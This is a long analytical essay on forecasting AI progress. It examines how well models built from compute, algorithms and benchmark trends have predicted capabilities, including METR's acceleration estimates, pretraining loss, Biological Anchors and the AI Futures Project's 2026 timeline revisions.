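Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate as one reason the true acceleration could be smaller. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. After an earlier jump at Anthropic, Todd's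 *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that the company had been behind on the ECI and might simply have caught up.

Late adoption is only part of the explanation. METR judges that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of it. Reinforcement learning mostly comes after pretraining, so it also cannot easily explain the unusually fast fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026. Anthropic's acceleration most likely combines a one-time gain with real feedback, but the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

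A forecast depends heavily on how much of the recent acceleration was a one-time step and how much came from AI speeding up research. Suppose effective compute now grows by 2 orders of magnitude a year and the target is 6 orders of magnitude away. If the acceleration was all a one-time step, growth stays at 2 and the target arrives in 3.0 years. If AI instead raised growth by a factor of 1.7 while effective compute rose by about 2 orders of magnitude, the simple law gives *f* = log₁₀ 1.7 / 2, or about 0.12. Growth then keeps rising from its current rate, and the target arrives in 1.5 years.

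Davidson thinks METR's findings make an accelerating loop more likely, but says it "could go either way". Progress sped up considerably without faster compute growth, which counts against the view that compute already limits research tightly. Compute could still become the limit later, especially if many better algorithms work only at larger scale. Davidson adds that there is still a case for faster progress even if AI's role is in doubt, because if reinforcement learning caused much of the speed-up, research effort produces larger gains than forecasters had assumed.

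### Why a six-week delay costs only days

Forecasters can also use these models to estimate the effect of deliberate slowdowns. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect.

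The main reason is that the AI Futures Project assumes Anthropic's researchers keep finding better algorithms, since they still have their existing models and can run experiments. When pretraining starts, the new model benefits from everything they have learned in the meantime. Research loses only the extra help that a newer model would have given them.

The simple law can show how small that loss is. Suppose research speed rises with the 0.2 power of the effective compute behind the model researchers use, and effective compute grows by 2 orders of magnitude a year. In six weeks it grows by 0.23 orders of magnitude, so by the end an up-to-date model would make research 10^(0.2 × 0.23) = 1.11 times as fast as the old one. The difference averages about 5% over the 42 days, which is a loss of roughly two days. These values are illustrative, but the resulting delay is the same size as Lifland's.

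A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because researchers always work with a slightly older model, which slows the feedback loop throughout.

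The estimate of 2 to 3 days would be too low if research depended more on the delayed run. Researchers may need a very large training run to discover which methods work at that scale, in which case six weeks without one would also delay algorithmic progress. If all progress stopped until pretraining began, the delay would be the full six weeks.

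## From inputs to measured capability

A forecaster who predicted investment, chips, algorithms and feedback correctly would know how much effective compute future models will have, but not how well they will do on a test. Predicting scores also requires estimating how they depend on effective compute, and that estimate adds its own errors.

### The S-shaped link

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues describe how benchmark scores depend on capability with an S-shaped curve:

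score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope *k* is large if the questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them.

Suppose each order of magnitude of effective compute raises *k*(*C* − *D*) by 2. The table shows the effect of misjudging effective compute by half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.

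| Forecast score | Actual score if effective compute is lower than forecast | Actual score if effective compute is higher than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 98.1% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

The same error of half an order of magnitude in effective compute changes the score by 23 points in the middle of the curve and by less than 2 points near the ends. Forecasters who choose benchmarks close to the ceiling will therefore look accurate whatever their method. The error in years does not depend on the score. If effective compute grows by 1.04 orders of magnitude a year, as in the halved-compute example, the error equals about six months of growth.

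The errors are also asymmetric away from the middle of the score range. For a forecast of 95%, a shortfall in effective compute lowers the score by 7.5 points, while an equal surplus raises it by only 3.1. A forecaster who considers shortfalls and surpluses of the same size equally likely should therefore expect an average score below 95%.

Analysts who infer capability from scores have the reverse problem, because a small error in a high score implies a large error in capability. At 50%, an error of one percentage point corresponds to 0.02 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about a week of progress. Mistaking 98% for 99% corresponds to 0.35 orders of magnitude, or four months, and one wrong answer in the key to a hundred-question test can cause that mistake. Ho and colleagues note that such errors can keep the highest possible score below 100%. If 3% of the key is wrong, a model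 that answers every question correctly scores 97%, so a forecast of when models will reach 99% has no correct date.

Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks, which gives little information about how much better a model must become to succeed. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, so forecasts that rely on it will tend to predict success too late. In late 2025 they ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the most difficult benchmarks. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on it and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A perfect score implies infinite capability in the formula, so it can only set a lower bound on a model's capability.

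### From an index to a time horizon

Combining many benchmarks in one index gets round the flat ends of the curve as long as some of the benchmarks are in mid-range. Forecasters often convert index points into time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship, which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon:

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

An error of 0.1 in *C*, about two months of progress at the frontier, changes the predicted time horizon by a factor of 1.4. Estimated growth in frontier capability ranges from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, a difference that adds up to 0.66 units over three years. As a result, Ho and colleagues' forecast of a 17-week time horizon for October 2028 has an elevenfold interval, from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

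The relationship may not be this smooth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that the time horizon responds equally to every 1% increase in effective compute cannot hold exactly across this range. A forecaster who extrapolated from the easier range would overestimate later progress.

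Human completion times are also uncertain. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much this matters. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would multiply or divide time horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of 7 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast date by about eight months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

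### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining loss seems a natural link between inputs and scores because it follows fairly predictably from model size and data. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). This average is also called log-perplexity.

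In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence from pretraining, and that loss is therefore key to understanding progress. OpenAI measured its models' loss on the company's own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40%.

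Loss then hardly changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from post-training and reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the main form of post-training for reasoning, a model practises tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. Reasoning also uses more compute at inference, when the model answers a question. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra inference compute lowers the base model's loss.

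The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's response to Pachocki. The index is Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on the ECI. At that rate, o3's loss, which was 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, would predict a gain of less than 1 point, but o3 scored 22 points higher. The remaining 21 points equal about a year and a half of progress at the recent ECI rate of 14 points a year. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also improved, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

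*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI. The two still agree fairly well here, since Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

A forecast based on effective compute has the same gap if it includes only pretraining. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute. That is a 50-fold increase, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, on top of any growth in the total, but the developer cannot repeat it. An analyst who overlooks the change will probably credit the gain to algorithms and expect it to continue. Inference compute can also grow faster than training compute for a while, until each answer costs too much.

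How much these omitted inputs matter depends on the test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also notes that more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months, so scores over time do little to separate their effects.

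In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models improve beyond what their loss predicts. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from their release dates and their base models' loss. At constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the growth at the open-weight frontier. A forecaster who predicted loss perfectly but ignored everything else would have missed about half of the progress. The estimate includes everything else that improved over time, including any tuning to the benchmarks, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

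### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

The pattern reversed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and finds that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

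One explanation for the fast decline is that AI now helps researchers improve pretraining, as in the feedback loop described earlier. Another is delayed scaling. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, much of the decline was a one-time catch-up.

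The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement, a concern raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small. Newer models may do well on that set simply because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov's results are evidence against this explanation, at least for open-weight models, because they hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code.

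These explanations lead to very different forecasts. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching 0.70 from 0.76 would take about 5 months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one. If the recent decline was catch-up, the average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide and gives a year and a half.

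Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer published in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides some further evidence. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies use different test data, so analysts can compare only the shapes of the curves. Delayed scaling at OpenAI would produce this difference in shape, since Anthropic had less to catch up on. But it would not explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

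METR compared OpenAI's loss curve with two capability indices, the ECI and its own METR Capability Index (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), and neither showed a matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between this skill and pretraining. If so, a forecaster who relied on loss would have predicted too little progress in 2024 and 2025 and, after adjusting to the new slope, would predict too much.

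### Few models connect compute to capability

Including every input in a forecast helps only if data show how those inputs affect capability. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. Costa found estimates of training compute for 43 of them and METR time horizons for 26, but both for only seven.

The overlap is small because open and closed models tend to lack different data. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Anyone who fits a line to the seven complete cases has to extend it to recent models whose compute is unknown. Costa also warns that such a line cannot show whether compute, algorithms, data or inference effort produced the improvement.

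Filling the gaps with guesses is risky. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. An analyst who assumed 5 × 10^26 for a model that used 10^26 would overestimate compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude and attribute gains from better methods or data to compute.

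### When the test changes

A test can change or become too easy before a forecast can be checked. Anthropic describes a benchmark that measures whether AI systems can reproduce published research. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. A long-range forecast therefore needs a way to relate scores on an old test to scores on its replacement.

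Even a new version of the same test can change the trend. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon tasks. If the new version had multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, plotting the new horizons against the old ones on logarithmic scales would give a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one.

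A doubling time of 7 months under version 1.0 would then become 5.8 months under version 1.1, although no model had changed. Over five years, forecasts based on the two rates would differ by a factor of 3.4. An analyst who used old measurements for early models and new ones for later models would see an acceleration caused by the change in tasks. The slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

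The choice of scale affects the result too. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in percentage points but 0.98 after a transformation that straightens the S-shaped curve, so much of the apparent difference seems to come from where the scores lie on the curve. Six systems are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and MMLU-Pro changes the questions and the number of answer options.

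The ECI links old benchmarks to the ones that replace them by using models tested on both. The study by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The index also reduces each model's capability to a single number, so even a perfect forecast of the index would leave errors for individual benchmarks. For example, Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images.

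### Shared measurements and correlated errors

METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's audit, or 73%. These measurements share tasks, human completion times and fitting methods, so an error in any of those can affect many measurements at once, as well as the forecasts that use them.

If *n* forecasts are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

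*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth only 1.8 independent ones. Adding more forecasts that use the same measurements cannot raise this number above 2.

The AI Futures Model, Whitfill and colleagues' model and a simple extrapolation of the time horizon differ in structure, but all three depend on METR's measurements. Suppose METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are too high by a factor of 2.3, the size of error that ErnestScribbler considered. The tasks that models can complete would then be shorter than their time horizons suggest. If time horizons double every seven months, all three forecasts of when AI will complete month-long tasks would be about eight months too early, and their agreement might be mistaken for independent confirmation.

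Different measures can share errors as well. Epoch AI cites a 2024 acceleration in METR's time horizon as consistent with the acceleration in the ECI. But reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check, and both measures rely heavily on such tasks. They could therefore agree while overstating progress on work that is harder to check.

Scoring a forecast with the measure used to produce it can hide the error they share. If a forecaster predicts a time horizon of 10 hours and METR then measures 10 hours, the recorded error is zero. But if the human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon is 4.3 hours, and a backtest on the same tasks would not reveal the problem. Above 16 hours, even the recorded error is unclear, because METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least" that level. Its result can't be used to tell whether a forecast of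 20 hours was more accurate than one of 100. Estimating the shared error would require another long-running programme that measures many of the same models on different tasks, and Costa finds that the field lacks one.

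## The record of models built from inputs

Nobody can yet score the dates that input-decomposition models forecast. But some models are old enough for analysts to compare their assumed growth rates with the actual rates and calculate how far each wrong rate moved the forecast date.

### Biological Anchors and Davidson's extension

Ajeya Cotra published Biological Anchors in 2020, when GPT-3, the most compute-intensive language model, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from several biological comparisons, including the processing power of the human brain and the total computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted these estimates, then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to find when a developer could afford that much effective compute. According to a post on Scott Alexander's blog,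 Astral Codex Ten, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In other accounts, the median ranges from 2050 to 2053.

Much of the early criticism concerned the biological comparisons. The evolutionary one, for example, counted only nematode worms, because all other animals together made little difference. But Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the forecast. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck. The forecast's stability also doesn't show that the estimate is right, since nobody yet knows the true requirement.

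In 2023, Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the requirement but added the effect of AI on research. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model divides hardware and software research into many tasks and lets AI take over more of them as effective compute grows. This moved the median forecast earlier, to 2043.

### How far the growth rates were off

In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data. The assumptions about spending and chip performance per dollar were close, but neither model included longer training runs. Their largest error was on algorithmic efficiency.

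By Alexander's figures, algorithms account for about three quarters of the forecast error. That share depends on Cotra and Davidson having expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. The 3.6 looks like a slip, because Alexander gives the same figure for the actual growth of training compute alone. Crox put the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year, which gives a different breakdown.

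| Input | Assumed growth per year | Observed growth per year | Shortfall (orders of magnitude a year) | Share of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 57% |
| Training compute | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.27 | 43% |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 10.7 | 0.63 | 100% |

Algorithms still account for the largest single error, but compute contributes more than Alexander's figures suggest. If training runs lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, longer runs explain 0.15 of the 0.27 orders of magnitude. The remaining 0.12 means that the assumptions about spending and chip prices together underestimated compute growth by a factor of about 1.3 a year. That error is small over one year but would compound to more than a factor of ten within a decade.

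All these errors made the forecast dates too late. If Cotra and Davidson had overestimated compute growth by 0.27 instead of underestimating it, the errors would have mostly cancelled, and they would have expected effective compute to grow 8.7-fold a year. The investment boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains little of the error about algorithms, though it is an obvious common driver. The estimate of 3.0 comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, so algorithms were already improving much faster than Cotra assumed before the boom.

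One error went the other way. Cotra's default inputs put the cost of the largest training run in 2025 at $1 billion, whereas Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released that February, cost about $400 million. Cotra's figure was 0.4 orders of magnitude too high, which offsets only about eight months of the shortfall in growth.

### Why Cotra underestimated algorithms

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

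She then assumed slower progress than this, lowering the figure from 1.7 to 1.3. She reasoned that researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but not to a transformative model that nobody has built, and that such a model might need progress on several separate problems. This adjustment accounts for 31% of her error on algorithms, measured in orders of magnitude. The other 69% was already in the evidence she started from. Alexander attributes that part to the choice of task, since matching AlexNet was easy by 2019.

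The factor of 3.0 is only an estimate, and the comparison of LLaMA models gives a central estimate of 6. If the true rate is closer to 6, algorithms account for 71% of the total miss instead of 57%.

### Running Davidson's model again

According to Alexander, Davidson's model puts human-level AI in 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's growth rates. But Crox also lowered the compute requirement, and each change separately affects the date of full automation.

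| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original central settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth of inputs only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox lowered the requirement after judging that AI systems from late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox counted up from the models of the time and got a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10^36 in the original. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% estimate was hard to support with data.

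The 2030 date is Crox's average across a central, a faster and a slower scenario. In the faster scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, which now almost certainly won't happen.

Corrected growth rates alone would have moved the forecast of Davidson's model from 2040 to 2034. The rest of the improvement depends on a judgement about how much research AI could already do, and neither Cotra nor Davidson could have made that judgement when they wrote. Separately, the two corrections bring the date forward by about 6 and 8 years, but together they bring it forward by only about 12, because removing part of the gap makes less difference to the date when growth is fast.

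### Was the method at fault?

Marius Hobbhahn, who criticized Cotra's fixed values, also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though with two more years of data. Cotra needed a higher central estimate or a strongly skewed distribution, because a symmetric range around the original estimate would have had to be implausibly wide. It would need a standard deviation of 0.28 orders of magnitude a year to put the observed rate at the 90th percentile. Nobody would have chosen such a range, since its 10th percentile would be −0.25, meaning that algorithms get worse by almost half every year.

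In a related criticism at the time, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent little effort on some of the numbers that mattered. He mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep improving, which turned out to matter little, but he also questioned the forecast for algorithms because it relied heavily on one study of image classifiers.

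Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he did not trust the biological comparisons and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. On this view, nobody in 1900 could have used compute to predict the date of AI, or that year's resources to predict when people would build aeroplanes. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

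Alexander replies that the model's structure held up. AI improved mainly through more compute, and researchers could express better methods as a multiple of compute, as Cotra had assumed. He regards reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, as too small a change to count as the shift Yudkowsky expected. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050.

The record since then supports the model's structure less than Alexander suggests. Reasoning training brought a large gain in capability with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. A forecaster can call this gain algorithmic progress after the fact, but could not have predicted its timing or size from past growth in efficiency. Yudkowsky, however, gave no growth rates that anyone could check.

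A reader in the comments on Astral Codex Ten suggested a different explanation: social pressure had largely settled Cotra's conclusion in advance. The reader argued that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted some other input until the date looked reasonable. When Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, the reader noted, she listed about five changes, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom over the rate because she knew of almost no other research, and that even rounding it up would have left the forecast far too late.

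The reader's suggestion is difficult to test, but if true, it would change how to judge the model. If a forecaster chooses inputs partly to reach a plausible date, correcting one of those inputs in hindsight does not show what they would have published with better data.

### The Direct Approach and its critics' inputs

Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, derives the compute requirement from a scaling law instead of biology. In a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022, months before Epoch AI published the model, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier questions) and 89 experts about quantities similar to the model's inputs. Working with the institute, Hadshar put their answers into the model.

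| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's early inputs | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 | About 0.48 |
| Annual growth in training spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% | About 250% |
| Median date from the model | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 | |

The later estimates are the factors of 3.0 for algorithms and 3.5 for the cost of training. Both groups of forecasters underestimated both inputs. At the midpoint of their ranges, spending accounts for about 60% of the miss, and for Epoch AI's early inputs, spending accounts for most of the miss. In Biological Anchors the largest error was in algorithms, so forecasters cannot assume that the same input will always have the largest error.

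The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tournament forecasters. Their question on algorithms concerned image classifiers, and their spending growth is a 26-year average that Hadshar inferred from forecasts for 2024 and 2050. Even so, growth of 6% to 11% a year multiplies spending by only 5 to 15 over those 26 years, while growth of 3.5 times a year multiplies it by about 12 in two. The superforecasters also started low. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI puts the figure for 2023 at about $60 million.

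The forecasters had good reasons to expect slow growth. Some wrote that training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million, that money was getting tighter at Google and Meta, and that the supply of text would limit the size of models. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the need for spending, but developers spent more as compute became cheaper and more useful.

Disagreement about the model's structure was even larger. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked for the probability itself. Experts' inputs led to 65%, while their own estimate was 16%. The question put to both groups required world output to rise 15% above its previous peak within a year, and many forecasters evidently doubted that enough effective compute would cause such growth.

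In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246% a year, after deciding to follow the trend for all significant training runs and not just the largest. This and several smaller changes, including a lower compute requirement, moved the median to 2029, seven years earlier than with the early inputs. The new spending range was much closer to the later data, but its upper end was still just below the 250% growth on Epoch AI's current dashboard.

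### Grading AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, contains enough numerical predictions for a broader check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each measure's actual pace with the pace in the scenario. Progress on these measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The 65% figure depends on how the group combined its results. The group averaged within categories first so that compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

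AI 2027 predicted inputs more accurately than capabilities. Compute grew mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run, and OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, when the prediction was $18 billion. But AI 2027 also predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that most of its uncertainty comes from how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

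AI's contribution to research was also behind pace, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, rather than because progress since then had been slow.

A forecast's grade can depend heavily on which version is graded. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model behind AI 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.

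If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, so it moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August 2026, the group had revised its assessment of the pace to 70–90% of the scenario's.

### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later over 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. The first two revisions concern the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

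| Forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New measurements and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways to set the requirement |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change partly to new data. They cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, partly because recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on METR's fast trend. The cut also reflects METR's switch to a new version of its tasks, which gives a faster trend even for the same models.

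Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Assuming simple exponential growth, this judgement accounts for roughly a third of the 18-month change in his median.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision, changed the model more than the evidence. It added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It also introduced explicit simulation of training runs, because a better algorithm helps only once a developer has trained a model with it. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

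They illustrate the uplift method with a simple version in which uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central values are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

This gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff and corrected for one unusually strong model, gives November 2027.

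In the full model, the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But each method only sets how much effective compute is required, and the model then uses the same projection of effective compute to find the date. If that projection is too fast, all three dates will be too early.

New evidence prompted the November revision. Lifland and colleagues did not change the model's structure or distributions, but kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, the figure they had derived from METR's report on Anthropic. In these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in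 May 2026, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs than in most runs that match only the 1.7 figure.

Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Taking everything together, all the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

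Three revisions in the same direction could mean that the group reacts too cautiously to new evidence, since a forecaster who has already taken all the evidence into account should be equally likely to revise either way. But three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time, and the 2025 revisions went in the opposite direction.

The November forecast also depends heavily on a single estimate. Few runs of the model had predicted such a large speed-up, so the filter keeps only unusually fast runs. The forecasters take the mismatch as a sign that the model was wrong, but have not established which part. METR's underlying estimate has a wide range. If part of the acceleration was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, the filtered runs will overstate how quickly AI speeds up its own development, and February 2027 will be too early.

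## The record of trend extrapolation

Several of the AI Futures Project's revisions came from judgements about how much compute a milestone requires. A forecaster can avoid those judgements by extrapolating capability trends directly.

### One assumption in place of many

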